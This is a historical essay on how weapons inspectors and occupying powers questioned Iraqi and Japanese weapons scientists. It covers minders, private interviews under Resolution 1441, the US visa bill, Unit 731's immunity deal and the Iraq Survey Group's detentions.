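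The names were also useful outside interviews. Hatt (2001), in *Misunderestimated Arms Control*, draws on about three years as a British member of UNSCOM's advisory commission. He notes that inspectors can check where a country employs its highly qualified staff, which makes it harder to hide a programme. In the biological investigation, information about the conferences programme staff had attended helped undermine Iraq's cover story.

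The IAEA also wanted personnel records. In September 1991 one of its teams found some along with other papers from the nuclear programme and refused to give them back. Iraqi forces kept the inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days before letting them leave with the documents. Even if Iraq had nothing more to hide, it had reason to resist, because a list of weapons experts is useful to anyone who wants to recruit or kill them.

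### Fear, minders and prepared answers

Iraqi scientists took a risk when they talked to inspectors. An official, known as a minder, often sat in on the interview. UNMOVIC describes how hard it was to get information without endangering people who made a mistake or embarrassed the regime. A scientist could get into trouble for a careless answer as well as a deliberate disclosure, so it was safest to say little and stick to the official account.

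Iraq did not always produce the people inspectors asked for. This was sometimes obstruction, but Hatt warns that even a cooperative government cannot always find key staff at short notice, and that nobody should expect their memories to be perfect.

Iraq's official account was often false. Iraq later acknowledged that it had decided in 1991 to limit its disclosures to keep some of its weapons and capabilities. It told inspectors that Al Hakam, its main biological weapons plant, was for making products such as vaccines and single-cell protein (protein made from microbes). Iraq had decontaminated, replastered and repainted the plant before inspectors first arrived there in September 1991.

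The inspectors sometimes asked good questions but accepted the answers too easily. In 1991, while supervising the destruction of empty chemical bombs, they asked why some had unusual markings. The Iraqis replied that the marked bombs were for special chemical agents. The inspectors had no reason at the time to suspect anything else, and they let the destruction go ahead without recording the markings. Some of the bombs later turned out to be for biological agents, and UNSCOM had to ask Iraq for video footage to work out how many there had been.

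### What changed after Hussein Kamel defected

Iraq's cover story for its biological program had begun to collapse before the defection. UNSCOM had learned of large imports of growth media, the nutrients laboratories use to grow bacteria, and Iraq could not explain them. *Examples of lessons learned* reports that pressure over these imports made Iraq admit in July 1995 that it had produced biological agents at Al Hakam.

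In August Lieutenant General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of Iraq's military industries, fled to Jordan. Iraq could no longer be sure what the inspectors knew. It handed over a large collection of documents and admitted that it had also made biological agents at Al Dora and another civilian site and loaded them into bombs and missile warheads. UNSCOM concluded that Iraq had "very substantially misled" it for four years, and it had to revise favourable conclusions it had already reported to the Security Council.

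Inspectors probably learned more from Kamel's departure than from his testimony. In Jordan he told UN interviewers that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons, a claim they could not confirm, and that the inspections had deterred it from starting again. He returned to Iraq in February 1996 and was killed within days. Any scientist considering talking to inspectors would have heard about his killing.

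After the defection, inspectors put more effort into interviews and document searches and developed specific procedures for both. They also became much more sceptical. Iraq's new declarations were long and detailed, but because it had destroyed many records, some of the figures came from memory or were best guesses. UNSCOM wanted documents or physical evidence instead.

This scepticism was reasonable after four years of lies, but it also led inspectors to disbelieve true accounts. UNMOVIC, looking back in 2007, judged that much of what Iraq had declared after 1995 was accurate. Cross-checking was good at exposing false accounts, but it did little to help a scientist who truthfully said that his team had destroyed its stocks but had no documents to prove it.

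### UNMOVIC's lessons on interviewing

UNMOVIC's history treats an interview as a special kind of inspection. The interviewers need detailed knowledge of the subject and a written plan of who will ask which question and when. They also need a suitable interpreter, and they should test the recording equipment just before they start.

Inspectors had often failed to follow this seemingly basic advice. Some audio recordings were unintelligible, and some videos were almost useless because the camera operators were untrained. When interviewers compared notes afterwards, they found they had understood the same conversation very differently.

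Language differences made interviews harder. Many of the UN's interpreters came from other Arabic-speaking countries and did not know local expressions, and few were likely to know the vocabulary of both missile guidance and microbiology. Two translators often read the same document differently. Many Iraqi scientists spoke fluent English, but UNMOVIC says inspectors should always assume that interviewees have a right to use their own language, because a slip in a foreign one could be dangerous.

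Some inspectors treated testimony like court evidence and analyzed its exact wording, a practice UNMOVIC considers hazardous. The risk is greater when the method depends on finding contradictions, because a translator's mistake can look like one.

Staff turnover was another problem. According to UNMOVIC, most UNSCOM inspectors took part in only one or two inspections, although a core group returned many times. As a result, the inspector who followed up on a contradiction was often not the one who had first heard it. But UNMOVIC also found that inspectors who stayed for years could become attached to a mistaken view and overrule newcomers who disagreed, so it recommended a mixture of long-serving and new inspectors.

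### What monitoring could do about knowledge

Interviews could establish what Iraqi experts had done, but did not remove their expertise. The UN relied on monitoring to keep the experts from using it. Resident teams in Baghdad inspected factories that could serve both civilian and military purposes, watched some equipment by camera and tagged missile parts. From 1996 they also checked imports.

The best evidence that monitoring deterred Iraq comes from missiles. Iraq hid some banned missile projects in 1992 and 1993 but stopped them once monitoring was fully running. It resumed banned missile work only between 1999 and 2002, when the inspectors were gone. UNMOVIC concludes that monitoring was an effective deterrent for chemical weapons as well. That is harder to show, because later searches found no sign that Iraq had restarted chemical weapons production even while the inspectors were gone.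 UNMOVIC was also judging its own system. Hatt thought highly of the inspections but felt that the monitoring often seemed "a futile endeavour".

Monitoring may even have helped preserve some of the expertise. Missile engineers kept in practice by working on permitted missiles, and *Examples of lessons learned* lists accumulated experience as one reason Iraq could resume banned work after 1998. At Al Hakam, which inspectors were visiting at the time, the staff spent several years after the war making small amounts of single-cell protein and biological pesticides. UNMOVIC thinks it highly probable that this work was a cover that let Iraq save the plant and maintain its production know-how.

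The skills Iraq kept were uneven. It made good mustard agent, but its sarin and two other nerve agents were only about 40 to 60 per cent pure, and it never managed to make a complete gyroscope for its missiles. UNMOVIC attributes these failures to a shortage of practical experience rather than money. This supports MacKenzie and Spinardi's emphasis on tacit knowledge, and it means that a programme rebuilt from Iraq's experts alone would have had the same weaknesses.

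Know-how also became a lower priority for the UN. In June 1998 UNSCOM listed the most important open questions and focused on weapons that Iraq could not account for, setting aside full verification of its research. This was sensible, since a missing warhead is easier to define than missing knowledge and the commission was losing support in the Security Council.

The IAEA was more explicit about the knowledge that remained. In its reports to the Security Council in the late 1990s, it found no sign that Iraq still had the physical means to produce a significant amount of material for nuclear weapons. But it noted that Iraq still had the know-how and the experienced people, and it based its monitoring on the assumption that they could exploit any relevant material or technology Iraq obtained. Hatt quotes a similar British government judgement from 1999 that Iraq could build a crude device in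 about five years if it had the necessary machinery and nuclear materials.

Monitoring could work as long as Iraq had to make its own nuclear material, because that takes large installations that are hard to hide. It was much less likely to detect a few scientists doing calculations on a computer. The IAEA also acknowledged that it would struggle if Iraq bought ready-made weapons material abroad. The main protection then would be other countries' controls on that material. UN inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 and did not return for almost four years.

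## Private interviews and interviews abroad under Resolution 1441, 2002–2003

When UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, they had the right to question scientists alone and to take them out of the country for interviews. The Security Council had granted these powers because minders had spoiled many interviews in the 1990s. In the sixteen weeks before the inspectors left, UNMOVIC held 14 private interviews in Iraq. Neither UNMOVIC nor the IAEA took any scientists abroad.

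### What the resolution allowed

The Security Council adopted Resolution 1441 unanimously on 8 November 2002 (full text in United Nations, *Security Council Holds Iraq in ‘Material Breach’ of Disarmament Obligations*, 2002). Iraq had to give UNMOVIC and the IAEA "immediate, unimpeded, unrestricted, and private access to all officials and other persons" they wished to interview. The inspectors could choose how and where to hold an interview, inside or outside Iraq, and they alone could decide whether an Iraqi official would be present. They could also help interviewees and their families travel abroad. Iraq had to name everyone who worked, or had ever worked, on its chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programmes.

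Under other paragraphs of the resolution, false statements or omissions in Iraq's declaration, and failure to cooperate fully, would put the country in further "material breach" of its obligations. The heads of the two inspection bodies, Hans Blix of UNMOVIC and Mohamed ElBaradei of the IAEA, had to report any interference to the Council at once. Blix, a Swedish diplomat, had run the IAEA until 1997, when ElBaradei succeeded him. The Council also recalled that it had warned Iraq of "serious consequences", which by then plainly could mean war.

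CASI, a Cambridge group that campaigned against the sanctions on Iraq, put online an early American and British draft that was stricter about minders. Under that draft, interviews "shall" take place without Iraqi observers, where the final text has "may". The change allowed inspectors to interview a frightened scientist with a minder in the room if the alternative was no interview at all.

The resolution imposed duties only on the Iraqi government. The Council did not require any chemist to answer questions, and it did not promise asylum or protection to one who did. It also did not decide which relatives counted as family or which country would take them in.

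### Why Washington wanted the scientists out of Iraq

The American case rested on the record of the 1990s. In *Iraq*, a report for the US Congress's research service, Squassoni (2003) notes that after the first few years most breakthroughs came from, or drew on, defectors and foreign intelligence. Many observers concluded that scientists would speak freely only where their government could not punish them. Some thought even interviews abroad would not be enough, because the government could punish scientists once they returned home. Charles Duelfer, a former deputy head of UNSCOM, believed the commission could have accounted for Iraq's weapons quickly if it had had 100 green cards (US permanent residence permits) to give away.

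Nadis reports in *Spiriting away scientists* that the Bush administration asked UNMOVIC to court defections aggressively, and that some American officials favoured removing weapons experts by force if they would not leave voluntarily. The Western Allies had done something similar at Jena and Farm Hall in 1945, but the German government had already fallen, and the scientists' relatives were not living under its police.

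At a press conference on 15 November, Blix said that most earlier interviews had gone rather well, but that Iraqi officials had clearly intimidated quite a number of the people interviewed, according to the UN summary quoted in the Iraq Inquiry's *Development of UK strategy and options, November 2002 to January 2003*. He understood the need for interviews abroad and called defectors a very important source, but he doubted that inspectors could take people out of the country without the Iraqi government's permission. When American pressure grew, he replied that his team would not "abduct anybody" and was "not serving as a defection agency".

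Blix also had to protect UNMOVIC's independence. UNSCOM had lost its reputation over its close ties to American and British intelligence. Blix told Britain's Iraq Inquiry (2010) that he and ElBaradei welcomed information from intelligence services but insisted on giving none in return. An inspection team that delivered Iraqi scientists to the United States would have had trouble keeping to that rule.

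ElBaradei's objections were more practical. On 23 December he said he would interview scientists abroad if he was assured that they could get political asylum or return safely to Iraq. According to a summary by the IAEA (2002), his spokesman said the agency still had to work out how much attention a scientist would attract by leaving, whether the scientist and the family both consented, and how to protect them afterwards.

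ElBaradei could not promise scientists asylum or a safe return to Iraq. Only a national government could grant asylum, and nobody outside Iraq could guarantee a safe return, which depended on Saddam Hussein's government. Relatives made the arrangement harder still. A scientist who left with a spouse and children would usually leave parents, brothers and sisters behind, and the more relatives came along, the less the journey would look like an interview. Critics also pointed out that the inspectors had no experience of resettling defectors.

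### The American visa bill

The United States could have offered the asylum itself. In November 2002, just before adjourning for the year, the Senate passed a bill to admit up to 500 Iraqi weapons scientists and their families in return for information. Fox News' *Bill Gives Iraq Scientists Safe Haven* quotes Senator Joseph Biden, a sponsor of the bill, as saying that Americans owed it to themselves to do all they could to disarm Iraq peacefully. The House of Representatives did not act on the bill. Biden reintroduced it on 23 January 2003, and the Senate passed it on 20 March, two days after the inspectors left Iraq and one day after the war began. LegiList, a site that tracks legislation, lists the bill's referral to a House subcommittee as the last action.

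The U.S. Senate's *Iraqi Scientists Immigration Act of 2003* (2003) required applicants to have worked on an Iraqi programme for weapons of mass destruction or the means to deliver them. They also had to have "critical and reliable information" about the programme, be willing to share it with the American government, and be in danger as a result. Spouses, children, parents and other relatives could come too, and did not count towards the 500. The Attorney General would decide each case, and no court could review the decision. Once in America, scientists would have to report their whereabouts and activities, answer all the government's questions truthfully, and sign away most rights to contest deportation. Those who complied could later become permanent residents.

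Paperclip had rewarded specialists for their work, whereas this bill would have rewarded them for testimony. A scientist who revealed a hidden stock of anthrax would clearly have qualified. But one who truthfully said that Iraq had destroyed everything in 1991 would have been repeating Saddam's own account, so it would have been hard to argue that the testimony was critical or put anyone in danger. The bill would therefore have favoured scientists who reported weapons over those who denied they existed, and it would have given applicants a reason to exaggerate.

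Senator Patrick Leahy, another sponsor, told the Senate on 20 March that many people believed the scientists feared execution if they helped the inspectors. The Congressional Record's *Iraqi Scientists Immigration Act of 2003* (2003) also records him saying that the scientists had so far refused to speak privately with UN inspectors, which was no longer true. He was more accurate about the ordinary route to asylum, saying that a recent law had accidentally abolished the fees that paid for processing asylum and refugee applications, which left the future of both programmes uncertain.

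### From refusals to 14 interviews

To identify whom to interview, UNMOVIC asked Iraq in December 2002 for the names of people connected with its weapons programmes. According to UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003), Iraq's answer left out even some people it had named in an earlier declaration. The nuclear list was much better. It named 430 key technical staff and gave their current workplaces, and the IAEA thought it covered the great majority of the important people.

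UNMOVIC then began asking people to be interviewed in Baghdad without an Iraqi observer. At first nobody agreed. In talks with Blix and ElBaradei in Baghdad on 19 and 20 January, Iraqi officials promised to "encourage" people to accept private interviews.

The promise of 20 January made no difference that month. A statement on the IAEA's website (IAEA, 2003) reports that on 25 January two more people refused to talk to UNMOVIC without a witness. An IAEA team flew to a former uranium plant at Al Jesira for a private interview, but the person there refused, so the team went ahead with an Iraqi official in the room. Two days later a man came to the Al Hayat Hotel with an official and insisted that the official stay as a witness. By 28 January UNMOVIC had made 16 requests for private interviews to 13 people and held none. Three of the 13 had refused both before and after the promise.

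The first people agreed to private interviews in early February 2003. Just before Blix and ElBaradei returned to Baghdad on 8 February, Iraq told UNMOVIC that three people who had declined had changed their minds. UN News' *UN officials conduct 3 more private interviews as inspections press forward* describes an interview of about four hours with a senior scientist and one of two and a half hours with a missile expert, both without an Iraqi witness. Most of UNMOVIC's private interviews took place in the three weeks before the inspectors withdrew.

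| Date | UNMOVIC's requests | Private interviews |
|---|---|---|
| 28 January | 16 requests to 13 people | None |
| Report of 28 February | 28 people | 3 people had changed their minds |
| 7 March | 38 people | 10 accepted, 7 of them in the last week |
| Withdrawal on 18 March | 54 requests | 14 held |

The final figures in Arms Control Today's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* suggest that about a quarter of requests succeeded overall, but the rate rose quickly, from zero in January to nearly two in three between 28 February and 11 March. In that later period, UNMOVIC held nine private interviews, while five others fell through because of a condition the interviewee set.

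The Iraqi government evidently could influence whether people agreed to a private interview, since so many scientists are unlikely to have independently become braver in the same few weeks. The February timing also suggests this, as three people reversed their decisions just before the next round of talks. Iraq was under growing military pressure, and Blix thought that outside pressure might explain its better cooperation on access to sites. The interview figures therefore probably reflect government policy more than what individual scientists wanted.

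### Witnesses and tape recorders

The IAEA held 17 interviews with people and at places it had chosen. Its *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003) describes how the conditions changed over the course of these interviews. At first, interviewees refused to talk without an Iraqi observer. Later they agreed to come alone but asked for the conversation to be taped. In the end, two people talked alone and without a tape.

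UNMOVIC refused to let private interviews be tape-recorded. On 11 March, a week before its inspectors withdrew, it turned away a chemical researcher who insisted on a recorder. In mid-February a senior scientist had come alone but declined UNMOVIC's format, and that interview did not take place either.

Scientists had good reason to want their private interviews taped. If inspectors raided a warehouse the week after an interview, the security services might suspect the scientist of having tipped them off. A recording, or a witness, could prove that the scientist had revealed nothing. But the government could also use a recording to check every answer, so for the inspectors a recorder had most of the disadvantages of a minder.

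The comparison between the IAEA's and UNMOVIC's results depends on whether a taped interview counts as private. Squassoni, writing in 2003, credits the IAEA with more success at private interviews than UNMOVIC, but notes that some interviews had a tape recorder in the room. UNMOVIC held 14 interviews with neither an official nor a tape recorder present, while the IAEA held only two.

It is unclear whether the stricter standard was better. The IAEA found most of its 17 interviews a significant help in understanding what Iraq could still do. From the list of names and talks with centrifuge experts, it worked out what had happened to the group that developed Iraq's uranium centrifuges between 1987 and 1991. Fewer than a third of its members still worked for the company that succeeded it, and the core team seemed to have largely broken up. Scientists could give this information without much risk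 because it did not contradict the government's account. Untaped interviews mattered more when the true answer might differ from the official one.

### Why nobody went abroad

Iraq had agreed by the end of December that weapons scientists could leave the country if they personally chose to, but in late February UNMOVIC was still examining the practical arrangements for interviews abroad. On 7 March Blix told the Security Council that it was hard to rule out undue influence on interviews inside Iraq and that he intended to request interviews abroad "shortly", but the inspectors withdrew on 18 March.

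The IAEA had made more progress before the withdrawal, having settled where interviews abroad could take place, how to guarantee asylum for those who wanted it, and whom to ask. In the final weeks it also interviewed three Iraqis who were already living in exile, but no scientist travelled out of Iraq for an interview under Resolution 1441.

The four months between the resolution and Blix's announcement look slow, and an American official could fairly complain that the inspectors had barely tried. But the inspectors had difficulty persuading people even to be interviewed alone in a Baghdad hotel, and no one is known to have defected from the Iraqi weapons programmes during the inspections. An earlier request might have produced a few volunteers, but nothing in the record suggests that many people were willing.

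### What each arrangement meant for a scientist

For a scientist deciding whether to talk, the questions mattered less than what the Iraqi government could find out and what it could do in response.

With a minder present, as in the 1990s, a scientist would repeat the official account whether he knew of hidden weapons or knew there were none, so inspectors learned little about which was the case.

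A private interview in Baghdad gave scientists more freedom to speak but also put them at more risk, because the government knew who had gone to the hotel and could ask about it afterwards. If a scientist revealed a secret, any inspection that followed might point back to the source. Scientists with nothing to reveal had even less reason to go, since they would come under suspicion without having any information to trade. Once the government began encouraging people to accept interviews, refusing could also annoy the authorities. A scientist might then go because an official had said to, and say what the official expected to hear.

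An interview abroad followed by a return to Iraq was probably the worst offer for scientists, because it was as conspicuous as a defection and left them as exposed to reprisal as before. Hussein Kamel had defected and was killed after he returned to Iraq.

Only permanent asylum for the whole family addressed scientists' fear of the regime, and even then the regime could still reach relatives who were not included. Asylum also raised the fear of prosecution, because a chemist who described making nerve agents was in effect confessing to work on a banned weapon, and neither the resolution nor the Senate bill promised immunity. The bill would also have denied permanent residence to anyone covered by an immigration clause on Nazi persecution and genocide. Iraq had used chemical weapons against its own Kurdish population, so some of its chemists might have wondered whether that clause applied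 to them.

The approaching war gave scientists another reason to wait. A scientist who stayed silent until April could talk without fearing Saddam if the Americans had removed him by then, and might still have something to bargain with. One who talked in February would face the consequences if Saddam stayed in power. The threat of force may therefore have made individual scientists less cooperative, even as it made the Iraqi government more so. This is an inference from the scientists' incentives, and no interviews from the time can confirm it.

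### The problem of a true denial

Even a completely honest witness could rule out only weapons he would have known about, and the inspectors were asking about the whole country. A technician who helped destroy Iraq's nerve agents in 1991, for example, might know that his team kept nothing back, and could describe the pit, the date and the colleagues who were there, but he could not show that no other team had kept a store.

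Looking back at its work, UNMOVIC concluded that Iraq had to prove a negative, which "in many cases is a mission impossible". It attributed this difficulty to Iraq's early lies and secret destruction of weapons, which had lost the country the trust that might have let inspectors accept an incomplete account. South Africa and Libya, which admitted to past programmes and invited inspectors in, had much less trouble getting their declarations accepted.

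Physical evidence could partly support a denial. Iraq said that it had destroyed 157 R-400 bombs, built to carry biological agents, at one site in 1991. In early 2003 Iraqi workers dug there while inspectors watched, and the remains they found, together with earlier finds, accounted for 128 of the bombs. This made Iraq's account more credible, but the remains could not show how much agent Iraq had produced. A sceptic could therefore accept that the bombs had been destroyed and still believe that Iraq had a hidden stock of agent.

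By February Iraq was also supplying names of people who had taken part in the destruction. On 7 March Blix reasoned that a government able to name the participants so precisely must surely have kept records of what they destroyed. He was less sure in 2010, when he told the Iraq Inquiry that he had shared the common view of the Iraqis as very good bookkeepers, and so had become suspicious when their figures did not tally. He now thought their bookkeeping had perhaps been worse than that, especially in the rush at the end of the 1991 war, when people had buried things without recording it, which could explain gaps in the accounts.

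Interviews with those participants might have helped fill the gap, but the inspectors ran out of time. According to the United Nations' *UN Inspectors Found No Evidence of Prohibited Weapons Programmes* (2003), Blix said in June 2003 that they had questioned only a handful. The people they did not reach included scientists involved in destroying anthrax. Blix added that the credibility of all the interviews, including the private ones, was in doubt because of the regime.

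Many people outside the inspectorate saw refusals and obstruction as signs of guilt. Squassoni describes the reasoning of those who thought inspections could never provide enough assurance. They took obstruction as a sign or even proof of concealment, gave little weight to cooperation on procedure, and saw a search that found nothing only as evidence that inspections were weak. Anyone who reasons this way will remain at least as confident that there are weapons, whatever the inspectors report. They can also dismiss a scientist's private denial by saying that somebody had coached the witness.

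A scientist's refusal to be interviewed in private is evidence of hidden weapons only to the extent that scientists are more likely to refuse when there are weapons to hide. Suppose, for illustration, that 95 per cent would refuse if there were weapons and 90 per cent would refuse if there were none, because they are afraid in either case. An observer who put the chance of hidden weapons at 50 per cent should then raise it to about 51 per cent after one refusal. Thirteen refusals would raise it to about 67 per cent, but only if each scientist had decided independently. If all 13 were responding to the same orders or the same fear, their refusals together would be only slightly stronger evidence than one refusal.

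A denial is most credible when the speaker has the least reason to lie. The best witness would therefore have been a scientist living abroad whose family was safe and who had already been granted asylum, regardless of the answers given. No such interview took place, and the Senate bill was unlikely to lead to one because it made admission depend on providing critical information.

### Whether refusals were non-compliance

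The legal case for counting the refusals against Iraq was respectable. The resolution required the government to provide private access, and in January UNMOVIC had none. Some of the witnesses whom scientists insisted on having present were Iraqi officials. More scientists later accepted private interviews, which suggests that the government could have done more from the start. The case was also practical, since a government that faces no consequences when its scientists refuse has a strong incentive to make sure they do. Blix told the Council that Iraq's efforts, three to four months after the resolution, could not count as the "immediate" cooperation it required.

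However, the duty to give access belonged to the state, and a scientist might refuse for personal reasons, without orders from any official. Inspectors could not tell whether a scientist was following instructions or was simply afraid. Punishing the state for refusals would also encourage it to order people to attend, and a scientist who attends under orders is not a much better witness than one with a minder. Blix told the Council on the same day that Iraq had sometimes tried to attach conditions to the inspectors' rights but had not so far persisted in any of them. By then seven people had accepted interviews in a single week.

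Iraq's failure to provide private access in January 2003 was probably a breach of the resolution, or close to one, and Blix was right to report it. But it was very weak evidence that Iraq had weapons, because scientists who were still terrified of the government would have refused interviews in much the same way if the weapons had been destroyed. Blix made a similar point about missing weapons in June 2003, when he warned against concluding that something existed "just because it is unaccounted for". The American-led search after the invasion found no stockpiles.

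The Security Council never voted on whether Iraq's conduct after November 2002 amounted to a further material breach. When the inspectors left Iraq on 18 March 2003, UNMOVIC had 31 lists of Iraqi personnel. Five of the lists named people who had handled or destroyed banned weapons, and inspectors had not questioned most of those people.

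## Questioning scientists after their government has fallen: Japan, Iraq and Syria

Scientists whose government has fallen no longer need to fear its police, but they may face prosecution for their work. A chemist who tells an investigator how he filled a bomb with nerve agent may be confessing to a crime. In Japan after 1945, the Americans dealt with this by letting the scientists escape prosecution. In Iraq after 2003, they detained many of the leading experts and questioned them without charging them or promising them anything. In Syria, the government that replaced Bashar al-Assad's in December 2024 has let international inspectors interview former weapons experts while its own police arrest people who worked on the same programme.

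### Unit 731 and its American investigators

Unit 731 was the centre of Japan's biological weapons programme. Shiro Ishii, an army doctor, set it up in the 1930s near Harbin, in Japanese-occupied Manchuria. Its staff infected prisoners with plague, anthrax and other diseases to study how they died, and spread plague-infected fleas over Chinese cities. One of its senior officers later estimated that it killed at least 3,000 prisoners. When Soviet troops invaded in August 1945, the staff killed the remaining prisoners and blew up the buildings. Most of the staff escaped to Japan.

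The first American investigator, Murray Sanders, arrived that autumn from Camp Detrick, the US Army's biological weapons centre in Maryland. His interpreter, Ryoichi Naito, turned out to have worked for Ishii. Naito described how the organisation was set up but denied that it had experimented on people. Sanders said decades later that General Douglas MacArthur, who ran the occupation, had let him promise the scientists that they would not be charged with war crimes.

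Arvo Thompson, also from Detrick, questioned Ishii himself in early 1946. Ishii talked about bombs, denied the human experiments and said he had no records left. Thompson noticed that supposedly independent witnesses agreed so closely that somebody had probably told them what to say.

The fall of the wartime government had not produced honest answers. Ishii no longer had to fear his superiors, but the Allies were preparing to try Japan's leaders in Tokyo, and a visiting lieutenant colonel's oral promise gave him little protection.

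Officers of the unit captured by the Soviets ended the stalemate by describing the human experiments to them. As a result, Soviet prosecutors asked in January 1947 to question Ishii and two colleagues. The Americans now knew what to ask about, and Ishii had good reason to prefer them to the Russians. When a third investigator, Norbert Fell, came in April, Ishii offered to tell everything in return for written immunity for himself, his superiors and his subordinates. By June Fell had a 60-page report on the human experiments, which 19 of the researchers had helped to write, and the promise of about 8,000 microscope slides of tissue from more than 200 victims. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff let the Soviets interview Ishii under American supervision, but only after American experts had questioned him, and ordered that the Japanese not mention those earlier interviews.

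Edwin Hill and Joseph Victor made the last visit in the autumn of 1947. They interviewed the researchers individually, taking one disease at a time, and collected the tissue samples.

### The decision in Washington

In May 1947 MacArthur's headquarters told Washington that it could probably get more information from the scientists by assuring them that what they said would stay in intelligence channels and would not be used as evidence of war crimes. A committee of the State, War and Navy departments considered the proposal. In August a working group recommended giving the assurance, arguing that the data's importance to national security would "far outweigh the value accruing from 'war crimes' prosecution".

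The officials who excused these crimes noted that the United States was prosecuting German doctors at Nuremberg for experiments on human beings. That August the court convicted 16 of the defendants, and the Americans later hanged seven of them.

The State Department objected to a formal promise because it thought one could cause serious embarrassment later, and it argued that the investigators could get the data without one. It was probably right about the data. Fell had the 60-page report two months before the working group made its recommendation, so oral assurances had been enough. Ishii and his colleagues never stood trial before an American court or the Tokyo tribunal.

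### What the data were worth

Hill and Victor were delighted with the data they had collected. In December 1947 they wrote that they could not have obtained such data in the United States because of scruples about human experiments. The data had cost 250,000 yen, which they called "a mere pittance" compared with the cost of the original research. They also hoped that the men who supplied it would be spared embarrassment.

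Fell's assessment is more useful because it identifies what was new to the Americans. He judged that they were well ahead of the Japanese in large-scale production, in munitions and in the study of how weather affects an attack. The human experiments were the exception, because American researchers knew how much anthrax killed an animal but could only guess at the lethal dose for a person. Fell thought the Japanese results might prove invaluable when combined with the animal data.

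The Japanese data do not seem to have settled how large a dose makes people ill. In the mid-1950s the US Army began infecting volunteers with Q fever and other diseases, partly to answer that question. The United States had therefore given up prosecuting mass murder in exchange for data that only partly filled one gap in its knowledge. Nobody could be sure in 1947 that the data would fall short, but Fell's comparison had already shown that the gap was narrow.

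The American decision was also meant to keep the data from the Soviet Union. Officials worried that a public trial would reveal it. They could only partly control what the Soviets learned, since the Soviet army had captured members of the unit. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons programme, later wrote that the army had also captured papers, and that Soviet builders used the unit's plans for a plant at Sverdlovsk.

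### The trial at Khabarovsk

In the last week of 1949, the Soviet Union tried 12 captured members of the Japanese army before a military court at Khabarovsk, in the Soviet Far East. They included General Otozo Yamada, who had commanded the army's forces in Manchuria, and several officers of Unit 731. All admitted guilt, and the court sentenced them to between 2 and 25 years in labour camps. Twenty-five years was the maximum because the Soviet Union had abolished the death penalty in 1947 and did not restore it until January 1950. The last of the surviving prisoners went home in 1956.

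American officials dismissed the trial as propaganda. There was reason for doubt, because the Soviet Union had staged show trials in the 1930s and had held these defendants for more than four years. But the officials had a 60-page report in their own files that described the same experiments. The journalist John Powell published some of the American documents in 1980 and 1981, and they confirmed the core of what the defendants had said.

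The Khabarovsk trial shows that a state can get testimony from people and still convict them if it holds them and has independent evidence. But such a trial may achieve little if nobody trusts the court. It also reached only the men the Soviet army had happened to catch. Among those it missed, Ishii died at home in 1959, and Naito helped found a blood bank that grew into a large drug company. Hisato Yoshimura, who had frozen prisoners' limbs to study frostbite, became president of a medical university in Kyoto.

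### What the Iraq Survey Group found

The Iraq Survey Group began its search in June 2003 with more than a thousand people. David Kay, who had led the inspectors in the Baghdad car park in 1991, directed the search as a special adviser to the head of the CIA. Charles Duelfer, who had once wished he had 100 green cards to give away, replaced him in January 2004 and completed the group's main report that September.

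The group found no stockpiles, only some chemical munitions from before 1991. It concluded that Saddam Hussein had ended the nuclear programme in 1991 and that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons that year. Iraq also appeared to have destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 and 1992, although the group could not document this completely. Duelfer thought Saddam had wanted to rebuild some of these capabilities once sanctions ended. He based this on what Saddam's officials said, because the group found no written plan.

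Iraq's weapons expertise had survived better in some fields than in others. In the nuclear programme, the group wrote, "the intellectual capital decayed in the succeeding years". But it thought that the way Iraq had organised its chemical industry after the mid-1990s had preserved the knowledge needed to restart chemical weapons production. It estimated that Iraq could have set up an elementary biological programme within a few weeks to a few months. A plausible explanation is that chemists and microbiologists can keep in practice in civilian plants, while Iraq had no civilian work on uranium enrichment. If so, twelve years of disuse damaged the nuclear expertise, a much shorter time than the two generations MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest it would take to lose it altogether.

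### How the scientists' accounts compared with what they had told the UN

The scientists mostly repeated what Iraq had been telling UN inspectors since 1995, that the weapons were gone. This time the Americans could search anywhere, and the searches confirmed what the scientists said, although some of them had been hiding things.

- Mahdi Obeidi, who had led the work on uranium centrifuges, had buried documents and centrifuge parts under a rose bush in his garden in 1991. He handed them over in June 2003.
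- A biologist had kept a vial of live botulinum bacteria in a refrigerator at home since 1993.
- Iraq's intelligence service had run small undeclared laboratories to study poisons, mainly for its own operations and not for the battlefield.
- Rihab Taha's team had disposed of anthrax in 1991 near one of Saddam's palaces. According to the group, the scientists had been too frightened to tell the regime where they had dumped it, so they could not tell the inspectors either.

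In the most instructive of these cases, UN inspectors found a gap in Iraq's account of its anthrax and reasonably suspected that Iraq was hiding some. The scientists were actually hiding an embarrassing disposal site from their own government. They probably would not have admitted this even in a private interview in 2003, because telling the truth was not safe until the regime fell.

The other items, especially Obeidi's centrifuge designs, would have helped someone restart a programme, but all of them were left over from programmes that had ended.

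### Detention without charge

The Americans held many of the senior scientists at Camp Cropper, near Baghdad airport. Amer al-Saadi, who had been Iraq's chief contact with the inspectors, surrendered in April 2003 after telling German television that Iraq had no banned weapons. He was right, but he was still in custody a year and a half later. Taha and another biologist, Huda Ammash, surrendered that May, and the Americans released them without charge in December 2005. Mohammed al-Izmerly, a chemist who had tested poisons on prisoners for Iraqi intelligence, died in American custody in early 2004. According to an Iraqi post-mortem, he died from a blow to the head.

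Detention gave the investigators repeated access to their witnesses, but it also gave the witnesses a reason to say whatever might get them released. At first that meant claiming to know about weapons. Senior detainees nevertheless denied such knowledge for months, which is better evidence than a denial made in a Baghdad hotel under Saddam. Jafar Dhia Jafar, the head of the old nuclear programme, gave much the same account while free in the United Arab Emirates, so long detention had probably added little to what the investigators could learn.

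In March 2005 Duelfer wrote that the questioning of the weapons detainees had been exhausted and no longer justified holding many of them. Taha and Ammash stayed in custody for another nine months.

The Americans never announced a clear amnesty for scientists who came forward. Obeidi had volunteered the most important nuclear documents found in Iraq, but American soldiers still raided his house and briefly arrested him. The CIA then moved him and his family to the United States. A colleague who heard about the arrest first would have concluded that coming forward was dangerous. Scientists also had to fear other Iraqis. Kay told Congress in October 2003 that a gunman had killed one scientist within hours of a meeting with a member of the Iraq Survey Group.

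It is hard to say how much information this kept from investigators. It probably slowed the search. People with real crimes to confess, such as those who had tested poisons on prisoners, had the most reason to stay silent. It probably did not change the main finding, because a hidden stockpile would have left traces in places that a thousand people could search.

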